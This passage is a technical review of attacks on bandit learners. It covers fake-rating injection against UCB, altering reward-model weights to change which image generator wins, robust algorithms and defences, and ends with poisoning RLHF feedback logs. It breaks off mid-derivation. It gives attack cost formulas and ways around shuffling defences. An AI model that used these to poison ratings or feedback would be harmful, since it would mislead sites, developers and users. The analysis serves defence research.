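Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, study an attacker who can keep adding records after launch. The attacker can't touch genuine feedback, and every fake reward must be a value the site accepts, such as a rating from one to five stars. Their attack on UCB only lowers rivals:

1. Wait until UCB has chosen a rival $\log T/\delta_0^2$ times, where $T$ is the length of the run and $\delta_0$ is a number the attacker picks.
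2. Add enough records with the lowest valid reward to bring the rival's average at least $3\sigma\delta_0$ below a safe lower bound for the target's average.

UCB can return to this rival only when the rival's bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$, exceeds $3\sigma\delta_0$, which happens when $t > e^{N\delta_0^2}$. The wait in step 1 ensures that the run ends before then, so one batch of fake records per rival is enough. If a sudden burst of bad ratings would look suspicious, the attacker can split the batch into smaller ones with pauses between them.

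The researchers simulated this attack with ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and made the least popular one the target. In runs of a million records, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker added the fake ratings all at once or in batches of up to ten. It chose other films the remaining 0.32% of the time, nearly all during the wait in step 1. The researchers set $\delta_0=0.2$, so UCB chose each of the nine other films 346 times, or 3,114 rounds in total, before the attacker acted. When the attacker added the same fake ratings at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

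The attack needs a target whose average rating is clearly above the lowest possible rating. With this experiment's settings, the theorem requires a gap of more than 5, which no film can meet on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng, He and colleagues note that in practice it is enough for a lower bound on the target's average to be above the lowest valid reward at the time of the injection. A target that nobody likes fails even this weaker condition, because bad ratings can't push a rival's average below zero.

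Another assumption is that genuine ratings arrive only for the arm the algorithm has chosen. On a real film site, people also rate films they found through a search or a friend. Zeng, He and colleagues point out that these genuine ratings dilute the fake ones, and that if genuine ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake records at a steady rate too.

### Promoting a target that nobody likes

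In the 2026 paper, the attacker loses access at launch but can also add fake records that favor the target. Suppose ratings are 0 or 1, the target is a film that everyone dislikes, and the attacker adds 100 ratings of 1. The film's average starts at 1, so UCB shows it, but each showing adds a real rating of 0. The average falls to 0.1 after 900 showings and to 0.01 after 9,900. The attacker's advantage shrinks faster when the algorithm chooses the target more often.

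He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) report something similar on Amazon, where products' average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose after the sellers stopped buying reviews.

False bad ratings of a rival last longer than false praise for the target, because UCB rarely shows the rival again. However, the attacker needs many of them, because UCB gives a film with only a few ratings a large bonus, even if those ratings are bad. The attacker also has to do this for every rival, while praise for the target helps against all of them at once.

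An attacker can't control UCB by adding praise alone. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, each film starts with five genuine ratings, which gives it a bonus of more than 2 in a long run. The target's average can't exceed 1, so UCB would try the rivals almost immediately, however much praise the attacker had added. The sellers in the Facebook groups bought only praise, so their campaigns would not have controlled a UCB algorithm in this paper's sense.

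### The cheapest combination

The attacker wants UCB to choose the target in every live round. Let $T$ be the total number of records at the end of the run, including the fake ones, and let ratings range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\min}+R$. The attacker first chooses an elevation $\rho$, which is how far above $r_{\min}$ to keep the target's average until the end.

If the target is nearly worthless, its genuine ratings add almost nothing, and the $n$ fake top ratings have to hold up an average over roughly $T$ records. This average is about $Rn/T$ above the minimum, so the attacker needs

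$$n\approx\frac{T\rho}{R}$$

The fake bad ratings keep each rival's average close to $r_{\min}$. Its bonus must then be no larger than $\rho$, so the rival needs a record count $N$ with

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}}\le\rho,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N\ge\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\rho^2}$$

With $K-1$ rivals and only a few genuine records, the total number of fake records is approximately

$$C(\rho)=\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}$$

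Raising $\rho$ by 1% adds 1% to the first term and takes about 2% off the second. At the cheapest $\rho$ these two amounts are equal, so the first term must be twice the second. The attacker therefore spends two thirds of the fake records on the target and one third on all its rivals together. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best elevation and the total:

$$\rho^*=\left(\frac{18R\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3},\qquad C(\rho^*)=\frac{3T\rho^*}{2R}$$

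With $\rho^*$ written out, the total grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$.

The attack needs far fewer fake records when the target's true average is well above the minimum, because genuine ratings keep the target's average up and the attacker only has to lower the rivals' averages. With ten arms, $\sigma=0.5$, ratings of 0 or 1 and a million rounds, an attacker who knows that 20% of viewers like the target needs about 7,000 fake records. However, the attacker needs some way to learn the target's average. Zeng and colleagues' construction uses a cautious lower bound from the genuine log. Under the settings of their experiment, a film with an average of 0.5 would need about 130 genuine ratings before this bound rose above zero.

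The 2:1 split also depends on the algorithm. Thompson sampling leads to the same split because its randomness shrinks with the record count as UCB's bonus does. Under ε-greedy, the attacker can't reduce exploration by adding records, because the algorithm explores on a fixed schedule. The bad ratings only have to outweigh the good ones a rival might earn when the algorithm tries it. The number of records needed is proportional to $1/\rho$ instead of $1/\rho^2$, and the attacker splits them equally. Zeng and colleagues' formula gives about 31,000 fake records for ten arms and a million rounds, if the exploration probability is $10/t$ after the first ten rounds and the log contains only the attacker's records.

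### Why the attacker can't do much better

Zeng and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every way of choosing the fake ratings. Suppose the attack works, so UCB still chooses the target in the last round. By then, the target has nearly $T$ genuine ratings. If it is nearly worthless, its index can be only about $Rn/T$ above the minimum, even if every fake rating is as high as possible. A rival's average can't be below $r_{\min}$, so its bonus must fit within the same distance. With $M$ fake records for all rivals together, these two facts give, up to smaller terms,

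$$n^2M\ge\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)T^2\log T}{R^2}$$

Among all $n$ and $M$ that satisfy this, $n+M$ is smallest when $n=2M$, where it equals $C(\rho^*)$. So for a long enough run, no successful attack can have a noticeably smaller $n+M$ than the construction, and any attack that matches the construction's total must split it between $n$ and $M$ in nearly the same way.

The proof assumes that the number of genuine records per arm stays bounded as the run gets longer, the learner trusts every record in the log, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the target in every live round. The exact total and the split also require the target's true average to be much closer to the minimum than $\rho^*$ is. Zeng and colleagues show that a fixed share of the fake records, though not necessarily two thirds, must still go to the target if the attacker accepts other arms in some live rounds, up to a number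 comparable to the cost of the attack.

The result fits the trade in fake reviews less well than it may seem. Zeng and colleagues say that the emphasis on the target reflects what sellers do. But sellers praise their own products because that is cheaper, and few of the products in the Amazon study looked worthless. The products averaged 4.4 stars when He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio first saw sellers asking for reviews, although earlier fake reviews may have raised that average.

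### The film experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on a recommender simulated with MovieLens data. They counted ratings of four or more stars as 1 and lower ratings as 0, then drew each film's simulated ratings at random, using its real share of ones as the probability of a 1. The target was *Glitter*, which had the lowest share above zero (11 of 669, or 1.6%). The simulation also included the most frequently rated of the other films, and every film started with five genuine ratings.

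UCB chose *Glitter* in every live round of every run, for every number of films and every run length tested, up to a million rounds. As the runs got longer, the size of the attack approached the formula's prediction and the share of fake records for *Glitter* approached two thirds.

The researchers compared this with an attack that only lowers rivals' ratings. It stays active after launch and, whenever UCB chooses a film other than *Glitter*, lowers that film's rating within the valid range. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose other films in nearly half the rounds. Assuming that each of the nine rivals always appears to earn 0 would explain this. UCB keeps returning to them until their bonuses shrink to the level of *Glitter*'s index, which takes about 480,000 rounds because *Glitter*'s own average is only 0.016.

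The lowering attack has one advantage in this comparison, which is access throughout the run. Zeng and colleagues also tested a 2021 attack by Xu and co-authors that both promotes the target and lowers its rivals. The amount of tampering it requires grows with the inverse square of the target's true average, so it is extremely large for a film like *Glitter* and undefined for a film that nobody likes.

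The new attack again made Thompson sampling choose the target in every live round. It had a smaller attack cost than the lowering attack in every setting except the one with the fewest arms.

### How small is a sublinear cost?

Zeng and colleagues describe the number of fake records as sublinear in $T$, so its share of $T$ becomes negligible as $T$ grows, though it falls slowly. The following figures are calculated from the formula for $C(\rho^*)$, not measured in the paper, and assume ten arms, $\sigma=0.5$ and ratings of 0 or 1.

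| Total records $T$ | Fake records | Share of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 25% |
| 1 million | 124,000 | 12% |
| 10 million | 604,000 | 6% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 3% |
| 1 billion | 14 million | 1.4% |

For a run of a million rounds, the attacker adds about 124,000 fake records to a log with 50 genuine ones, so more than 99.9% of the log is false. The attack is "sublinear" relative to the number of rounds in the whole run, but on launch day the site has only the log. A team that expected 50 ratings would notice 124,000 without a statistical test.

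The formula leaves out some smaller terms. If four of each rival's five genuine ratings are positive, Zeng and colleagues' full construction adds about 89,800 top ratings to *Glitter* and 4,100 bottom ratings to each of the nine rivals, or 127,000 in all. *Glitter* starts with an average of almost 1. After about 873,000 showings to viewers who nearly all dislike it, its average has fallen to 0.11, but this is still above each rival's index of about 0.09, so *Glitter* stays ahead.

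On a shop like Amazon, this many reviews would cost around $2.7 million. A formula from He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio for the cost of a fake review includes making the product and paying tax and fees. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review comes to about $19, and a bad review of a rival at the same price would cost about $27. The typical product in their sample had 45 reviews when they first saw its seller recruiting. ETV Bharat's *Amazon Seizes 15 Million Counterfeit Products Globally In 2025* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025. Attempts are therefore common across the store, but that figure doesn't show that anyone has placed 124,000 reviews on ten products.

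Each fake record could be far cheaper on a site where a rating takes one click and no purchase. An attacker may also be satisfied with steering far fewer than all the live rounds, for example to get a new film a few thousand extra showings in its first week. The lower bound is of little use for estimating the cost of that smaller goal, and Zeng and colleagues don't calculate it.

### Larger logs and learners that discount them

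The formula assumes very few genuine records, and Zeng and colleagues leave larger logs to future work. More genuine ratings of a rival make its average harder to lower, but they also shrink its bonus, which the attacker would otherwise have to shrink with fake records.

For most rivals, the first effect is stronger. In the example with a million rounds, a few extra genuine ratings help the attacker only if fewer than about 4% of viewers like the rival. If 80% like it, the attacker must add about 17 more fake ratings for each extra genuine one. With 100 genuine ratings per film instead of five, the version of the attack that needs the fewest fake ratings needs about 12% more of them. With 1,000 genuine ratings per film, 200 times the original number, it needs about 80% more. The share of fake ratings that must go to the rivals also rises, to about 45% in the last case. A larger log therefore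 gives a site some protection, but the number of fake ratings needed grows much more slowly than the log.

Giving old records less weight has a more direct effect. If each logged rating counts as only a tenth of a live one, the attacker needs about ten times as many fake ratings of both kinds, which would be more than the million rounds in the example. The genuine logged ratings lose the same share of their weight. With only five per film, the site loses little, but a site with a good log would have to show many poor films again to recover the lost information. If the learner drops records entirely after a certain age, the fake ratings eventually disappear, the rivals' bonuses rise, and UCB tries them again.

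Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that without outside information, no learner can both benefit from an accurate log and ignore a misleading one. They compare two situations in which the logs look exactly alike and favor the first arm. In one, the first arm really is better, and in the other, live visitors prefer the second. A learner that benefits from the log in the first situation rarely tries the second arm, so in the other situation it collects too little evidence to discover its mistake. The result holds even if the log is infinitely long.

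The MIN-UCB algorithm takes as outside information a limit $V_a$ on how far arm $a$'s average in the log can be from its true live average. It calculates two upper bounds for each arm and uses the lower one. The first bound uses only live data. The second combines the live data with the log and adds an allowance of at most $V_a$ for errors in the log. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) uses a similar limit when the aim is to find the best arm with as few live trials as possible.

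Cheung and Lyu designed their algorithm for changed conditions, such as a company using American sales data for a launch in Singapore, and they don't test it against an attacker. But the rule would remove most of the benefit of adding fake top ratings for the target film. No matter how many the attacker adds, *Glitter*'s index can't exceed the bound from live data alone, and that bound falls as viewers reject the film.

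The attacker could still add bad ratings to the rivals, and how well that works depends on $V_a$. Suppose a rival has a true average of 0.8, the fake ratings have lowered its average in the log to almost 0, and the site has set $V_a$ to 0.1. This limit is too low, so Cheung and Lyu's guarantee no longer holds. But the rival's index stays at about 0.1 or higher while *Glitter*'s falls towards 0.016, so the algorithm eventually goes back to the rival. If *Glitter*'s true average were 0.3, setting the limit too low could stop the algorithm from showing the better film for the rest of the run.

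## Changing the reward model instead of the data

Suppose a team uses replay to find the best of several image generators. Each generator is an arm, and a reward model scores its stored images.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) shows that an attacker can change the winner by slightly changing the reward model's weights before the algorithm starts, without altering any stored image. Teams often download these models from public sites such as Hugging Face, so a tampered copy could reach them without anyone breaking into their systems.

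The attacker can't edit the log or interfere with the run, but must be able to read the log. This may be easier than it sounds, because the images in the paper's experiment came from public generators with random seeds numbered 1 to 100. Anyone who guessed the prompts and settings could probably produce nearly the same images, though the paper doesn't test this.

### How a desired choice becomes a constraint

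Suppose a linear reward model represents each image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and gives it the score $w^\top x$, where $w$ holds the model's weights. The attacker replaces $w$ with $w+\delta$ and wants the norm of $\delta$, which measures the size of the attack, to be as small as possible.

Each generator has its own stack of stored images. When the algorithm chooses generator $i$, it receives the next image on that stack. Write $N_i$ for the number of images it has received from generator $i$ so far, and $\bar x_i$ for the average of their feature vectors. Their average score is then $(w+\delta)^\top\bar x_i$, and the version of UCB in the paper picks the generator with the highest value of

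$$(w+\delta)^\top\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_i}}$$

For generator $a$ to beat generator $j$ at this step, the attacker needs

$$\delta^\top(\bar x_a-\bar x_j)\;>\;w^\top(\bar x_j-\bar x_a)+\sqrt{2\log t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_j}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}}\right)$$

The attacker knows every quantity in this inequality except $\delta$. Once the attacker has planned the earlier choices, the counts $N_i$ are fixed, and the order of the stacks determines which images go into each average. The inequality is therefore a linear constraint on $\delta$. Finding the shortest $\delta$ that satisfies a list of such constraints is a quadratic program, as in the attacks on stored rewards, but the attacker now solves for the model's weights.

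Most reward models are neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their weights. Hosseini and colleagues use a result about very wide networks, which behave almost linearly when their weights change a little:

$$\text{score}_{\theta+\delta}(x)\approx\text{score}_\theta(x)+\nabla_\theta\,\text{score}_\theta(x)^\top\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the score of image $x$, and it replaces the feature vector in the constraints. The relevant dimension is then the number of weights the attacker can change.

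### Three ways to plan the attack

In a *full-trajectory attack*, the attacker decides in advance which generator the algorithm should choose in every round after the first $K$, when it tries each generator once. In each of the remaining $T-K$ rounds, the planned generator must beat all $K-1$ others.

An attacker who only wants to keep the best generator from winning can use a *trajectory-free attack*. The attacker plans for the inferior generators to take turns and requires only that each one beat the best generator on its turn. With three or more generators, these constraints allow a different inferior generator to win the round. If that happens, the counts will differ from the plan, and later constraints will use the wrong averages. The attacker can check for this by running the algorithm privately with the altered weights.

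The *online score-aware attack*, or OSA, adds constraints only when it needs them:

1. Run the algorithm on a copy of the log with the current weights until the best generator is about to be chosen.
2. Add a constraint that the generator in second place must beat it in this round.
3. Find the shortest change that satisfies all the constraints so far, and continue the run with the new weights.

Despite its name, the attacker does all of this before the real run.

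| Attack | Constraints with 5 generators and 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Full-trajectory | 380 |
| Trajectory-free | 95 |
| OSA | Usually far fewer |

In simulations with up to 100,000 rounds, the number of OSA constraints grew only in proportion to $\log T$. This saves a lot of computing, because the time to solve the program grows with the cube of the number of constraints. However, OSA has no guarantee, because a later change to the weights can alter choices that earlier steps relied on. Hosseini and colleagues leave a full theoretical analysis to future work. In their tests, the changes OSA found were slightly longer than the shortest possible ones in low dimensions and almost equal to them in high dimensions.

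### How many dimensions the attacker needs

Hosseini and colleagues state that all three attacks have a solution with probability 1 if

$$d>(T-K)(K-1)$$

and no generator's features are confined to a lower-dimensional space. The right-hand side is the number of constraints in a full-trajectory attack. With five generators and 100 rounds, 381 features are enough. With 10,000 features, the attacker can dictate every choice for about 2,500 rounds. The paper therefore describes the delay before the algorithm finds the best generator as proportional to the dimension.

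Their proof treats the constraints as a system of equations, and they claim that the vectors $\bar x_a-\bar x_j$ are linearly independent. This is true for two generators but not for three or more, except in very short runs. With three generators and 100 rounds, there are 194 of these vectors, all built from the feature vectors of at most 99 images, so they can't be linearly independent.

The conclusion still follows from a different argument, which is not in the paper. If the feature vectors of the images themselves are linearly independent, the attacker can give every image any score. The attacker then picks a decreasing sequence of target UCB values, one for each round. After each image, the attacker sets the generator's average so that its UCB value will equal the target for the round when it should next be chosen. Before that round, its bonus is smaller and the targets are higher, so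 it can't be chosen early. If a generator should not be chosen again, the attacker gives it a very low score. The attacker can produce any sequence of choices this way, and needs only about $T$ dimensions instead of $(K-1)T$.

### Why more dimensions make the change smaller

A case with two generators shows why the attacker benefits from high dimensions. Suppose an algorithm looks at $n$ stored images from each of generators A and B and picks the one with the higher average score. A leads by a gap of $g=w^\top(\bar x_A-\bar x_B)$. To bring the two level, the attacker needs $\delta^\top(\bar x_B-\bar x_A)=g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest change that does this has the norm

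$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{g}{\|\bar x_A-\bar x_B\|_2}$$

and points from A's average towards B's. The further apart the two averages are, the less the attacker has to change.

The averages are further apart than the true means because of sampling noise. If each feature has independent noise with variance 1, then each feature's average over $n$ images has variance $1/n$. The expected squared distance is

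$$\mathbb E\|\bar x_A-\bar x_B\|_2^2=\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|_2^2+\frac{2d}{n}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the true means. The second term grows with every extra feature, even one that has nothing to do with quality.

The table uses a gap of 1, a squared distance of 2 between the true means, 50 images per generator and weights of length 1. Its last column shows the average lead A would still have if the altered model scored new images instead of the stored ones.

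| Features | Squared distance between averages | Smallest change | A's lead on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 402 | 0.05 | 0.995 |

With 10,000 features, 400 of the 402 units of squared distance are noise. The attacker's change is therefore almost entirely a fit to chance differences between the stored images, which statisticians call *overfitting*. It lowers the score of each stored image from A by about 0.5 and raises the score of each one from B by about as much. A new image wasn't part of the averages, so its score moves up or down by only about 0.05. The original and altered scores of new images from the same generator have a correlation of 0.999, so their ranking hardly changes.

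With 100 features, the attacker has to change what the model really prefers, and A's lead on new images falls by a third.

The ratio of features to images matters more than the number of features alone. With 5,000 images per generator instead of 50, the smallest change needed for the attack at 10,000 features would rise from 0.05 to 0.41. The argument also depends on each feature adding its own noise. If a model rescales every feature vector to the same length, extra features don't increase the total noise, so they don't make the attack easier in this way.

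Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound for the full-trajectory attack on UCB that has the same dependence on dimension:

$$\|\delta\|_2\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{T^3\log T\,\log d}{Kd}}\right)$$

The result holds with probability at least $1-2/d$ when $d\ge KT$. The proof assumes that the features are independent with variance 1, that $w$ and every generator's mean vector have length 1, and that under the genuine weights the best generator has a true mean score of 1 and all the others 0. It also assumes that the planned sequence uses each generator for roughly $T/K$ rounds. The paper describes the assumptions about means and weights as a simplification and conjectures that a similar result holds when the features are nearly independent.

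The proof again assumes linear independence, which fails with three or more generators. The $1/\sqrt d$ rate is still plausible, because the noise in one image has length about $\sqrt d$ and is nearly orthogonal to the noise in any other. Changing one image's score by $c$ without affecting the rest therefore requires changing the weights by about $c/\sqrt d$.

The bound gives a rate but not a useful estimate of the attack's size. Its constant is unknown, and if it were 1, the bound for three generators and 100 rounds would exceed 1, the length of $w$, until $d$ reached about 26 million. The attacks in the experiments were much smaller than that bound.

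### Changing the score of one image

UCB is even easier to mislead than the two-generator example suggests. It starts by trying each generator once. If the attack then stops it from choosing the best generator for the rest of the run, its estimate of that generator's reward is based on a single image.

With three generators, 100 rounds and the same assumptions about scores, the best generator ends the run with one image and a bonus of 3.03, while each rival has 49 images and a bonus of 0.43. If the best generator's image would score 1 without the attack and the rivals' images would average 0, the attacker has to lower that one score by about 3.6. This requires changing the weights by about $3.6/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 with 10,000 features, which is less than the 0.05 needed to make the averages over 50 images equal.

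This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from how the trajectory-free attack and OSA work when the attacker applies them to every round after the first $K$. It also shows why the attacker has to know the order of the images.

### What the experiments found

On synthetic data, all three attacks reached a success rate of 100% against UCB, with both linear models and neural networks. The paper doesn't define the success rate, which is about 25% when nobody attacks. It may be the share of rounds in which the algorithm avoids the best arm. Even without an attack, UCB would choose inferior arms in roughly 20 of 100 rounds if there were five arms and a gap of 1. If this interpretation is right, 100% means that the algorithm never chose the best arm in the rounds under attack.

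The researchers then compared five real image generators: Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3 and Openjourney. They took 30 random prompts from GenAI-Bench, a collection of test prompts, and produced 100 images per prompt with each generator. Of the two reward models, ImageReward scores how well an image matches its prompt, and the Aesthetic Model scores how attractive the image is. The attacker changed only a small part of each reward model's weights.

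OSA succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on about 80% of the prompts. In one example, altering the Aesthetic Model changed UCB's final choice from Stable Diffusion 3 to Openjourney. The results were similar for a network with random weights, so the attack doesn't depend on anything the reward models had learned about images.

Random changes to the weights had almost no effect, and the success rate stayed near 25% however large the changes were. The two-generator example shows why. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the line between the two averages, so with 10,000 features a random change has to be about 100 times as long as a planned one to have a similar effect, and even then it would favour the wrong generator half the time.

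In a 100-round test on a neural network with one hidden layer, the attack reached 100% success only when the layer had more than about 750 neurons. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which is more accurate for wider networks. But a wider layer also gives the attacker more weights to change, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

The attack also reached 100% against two other algorithms. *Explore-then-commit* tries every arm a fixed number of times and then keeps the arm with the highest average. It makes only one important decision, so the attacker needs only one constraint to stop it from choosing the best arm, as in the two-generator example. In the experiment, it tried each arm five times. With so few images, 1,000 features help the attacker as much as 10,000 features do with 50 images per generator.

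The other algorithm was ε-greedy. The attacker skips the rounds in which the algorithm picks an arm at random and adds a constraint only for those in which it would pick the arm with the highest estimated reward. To plan this before the run, the attacker has to know which rounds will be random, for example because the team uses a fixed random seed. Hosseini and colleagues don't discuss this requirement. An attacker without that knowledge could change the averages over all the stored images instead.

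### Two algorithms built to resist false rewards

Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on two bandit algorithms designed to tolerate some false rewards. It succeeded 100% of the time against both.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) assumes a limit $C$ on the total corruption, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward in that round. Its Fast-Slow algorithm runs two copies of a method that tries the arms in turn and drops any that are clearly worse. The slow copy runs in a random $1/C$ of the rounds, and the fast copy runs in the rest. The slow copy should therefore receive only about $1/C$ of the corruption, and the fast copy also drops any arm that the slow copy drops.

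This works when the false rewards are few, because a small random sample will contain hardly any of them. But a change to the reward model can shift every reward, and a random tenth of them then has the same shifted average as the whole. In the two-generator example, each reward moves by about 0.5, so $C$ is about 50 over 100 rounds. The guarantee allows a loss proportional to $KC$ times logarithmic factors. With two arms, this is at least 100 before any constants, and an algorithm that chose the worse generator every time would lose no more than that. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a loss proportional to $C$ is unavoidable for any algorithm that performs as well as UCB on uncorrupted data.

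Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, limit the number of false rewards instead of their size. At every point in the run, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each arm's rewards may be false, but the false ones can take any value. Their algorithm replaces the average in UCB with a robust estimate such as the *trimmed mean*, which discards the highest and lowest share $\alpha$ of an arm's rewards and averages the rest. Trimming removes a large false reward, and a few small ones barely affect the average. But if all 50 scores fall by 0.5, the trimmed mean also falls by 0.5.

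The settings in both tests are also questionable. Hosseini and colleagues ran Fast-Slow with a "corruption parameter" of 0.5. This can't be $C$ itself, because the slow copy would then have to run with probability 2. In the other test, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 and $\alpha$ to 0.1, but Niss and Tewari's guarantee for the trimmed mean requires $\alpha$ to be at least $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm discarded too little even for the kind of attack it was designed to stop. Better settings probably wouldn't have protected it, because trimming can't remove a shift that affects every reward.

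With 1,000 features, the changes to the weights had a norm of about 0.3 for Fast-Slow and 0.2 for the trimmed UCB. The two-generator formula gives similar figures if the simulated data had the gap and noise that the theory assumes. With 1,000 rounds shared equally among the arms, closing a gap of 1 takes a change of 0.35 for three arms and 0.29 for five.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that both algorithms were designed for an attacker who alters rewards during the run. The results therefore don't contradict either algorithm's guarantee. A different robust algorithm would have the same problem if it received only the scores. An altered model can give the stored images exactly the scores that an unaltered model would give to images from a worse A and a better B, and the algorithm can't tell these cases apart.

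### Shuffling the log

As a defence, Hosseini and colleagues propose randomly shuffling part of the log before the algorithm runs. The attacker planned for particular images to appear in particular rounds, so shuffling makes the averages in the attacker's constraints wrong. When they shuffled the first $T/2$ stored samples, the attack's success rate fell substantially, and shuffling more of the log reduced it further. They call this a partial defence and say a complete one remains an open problem.

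The single-image calculation may explain why shuffling works so well here. The attack may depend mainly on a low score for the best generator's first image. Shuffling usually puts a different image first, and the attack leaves that image's score almost unchanged. The altered image appears later, when one bad score among many matters much less, or not at all.

However, the attacks tested were all planned for the original order. Shuffling doesn't change which images are in the log, so each generator's average score over the whole log stays the same. An attacker who expects the team to shuffle can target these averages. In the two-generator example with 10,000 features, doubling the smallest change to 0.10 lowers the score of every stored image from A by about 1 and raises the score of every stored image from B by the same amount. This turns A's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1. B then looks better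 in almost any order, and in almost any reasonably large selection of the images. UCB would still try A occasionally but would settle on B.

Shuffling therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change and give up exact control over each round, but in this example the attacker can still determine the winner. Hosseini and colleagues don't test this kind of attack, so its success against a shuffled log is inferred from the derivation.

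### Checksums and new images

The paper calls the changes to the weights "imperceptible" because their norm is small. But a *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would reveal them, because changing even one weight changes the code. A team can detect a copy that was altered on another site or on its own server by comparing the copy's checksum with the one published by the model's developers. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the account that publishes the model, because the published checksum then matches the altered file. A team that has used the model before can compare it with its older copy, but any difference may come from a legitimate update.

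Another check is to generate new images from the winner and the runner-up and score them with the same model. The paper's experiments include neither check, but the two-generator example suggests how well this one would work. With 10,000 features, A still leads by 0.995 on new images after the attack. With 50 new images from each generator, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so A would clearly be ahead on the new images even though B wins in the log. With 100 features, A's lead is 0.67, and 50 images from each generator would still usually be enough to detect it.

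To pass this test, the attacker would have to make the model generally give B the higher score. That requires changing the weights by at least $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, however many features there are. Misleading an algorithm that uses only the stored images takes a change of 0.05. Because the weights have length 1, a change of 0.71 would also affect the scores of many other images, so users of the model would be more likely to notice.

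The attacker must not be able to predict the new images. If the log used seeds 1 to 100, an attacker could also generate images for seeds 101 to 150 and include them in the constraints. Setting aside part of the existing log as a test set has the same weakness, because the attacker has read all of it. Generating images costs money, but the team needs new ones only from the generators it is about to choose between.

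New images can also expose a mistake that involves no attacker. Hosseini and colleagues note that researchers tend to try many scoring methods, or keep adjusting one, on the same stored data. Someone who adjusts a scoring method until a favoured generator wins may be fitting the noise in that data, as the attacker does on purpose.

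## Poisoned feedback logs for language models

Many chatbots let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers also pay people to compare pairs of answers. The developers store these ratings and use them to train later versions of the language model, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Anyone who can alter the stored ratings, or submit enough dishonest ones, may be able to change how the model answers other users.

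### Prompts as contexts and responses as arms

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit problem. The prompt is the context and the whole response is the arm. The language model is the policy, because it gives every possible response a probability. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines the offline version, in which the developer learns from a fixed set of prompts, responses and human judgements. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) distinguishes absolute ratings of a single response, such as a thumbs-up, from comparisons between two responses.

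The comparison with a news site is loose, mainly because a language model has so many arms. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls the set of responses finite but "combinatorially large". If a model builds its text from 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 pieces each. Yahoo's log had hundreds of records for each article, but a feedback log rarely contains the same response twice. The model has to score most responses by their similarity to rated ones, so a false rating can also affect the scores of responses that nobody rated.

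Coverage is therefore always poor. Xiong and colleagues point out that common training methods need data covering the whole range of prompts and responses to reach the best policy, which is nearly impossible because there are so many possible responses. They prove that pessimism helps here too, but their proof assumes the ratings are genuine.

The bandit model also ignores the effect of a response on the next prompt. This doesn't matter for a single question and answer, but in a long conversation the user's next message depends on what the language model has just written.

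### What a comparison reveals

A comparison gives only a relative reward. The usual way to interpret it is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$ and that people prefer response $a_1$ to $a_2$ with probability

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, people choose it 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change that percentage, so comparisons can't measure whether either response is good.

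Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and prefer the first by 73 to 27. An attacker who can reverse stored labels must reverse 24 to make the second response win by 51 to 49. An attacker who can only add false comparisons needs 47, because each one adds a vote for the second response without removing one from the first. If careless raters reversed 24 labels at random, the first response would still lead by about 62 to 38.

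### Training directly on comparisons

A developer can fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. If the language model pursues the reward alone, however, it may start repeating pleasing but irrelevant phrases. The developer therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training:

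$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\bigl[r(x,a)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

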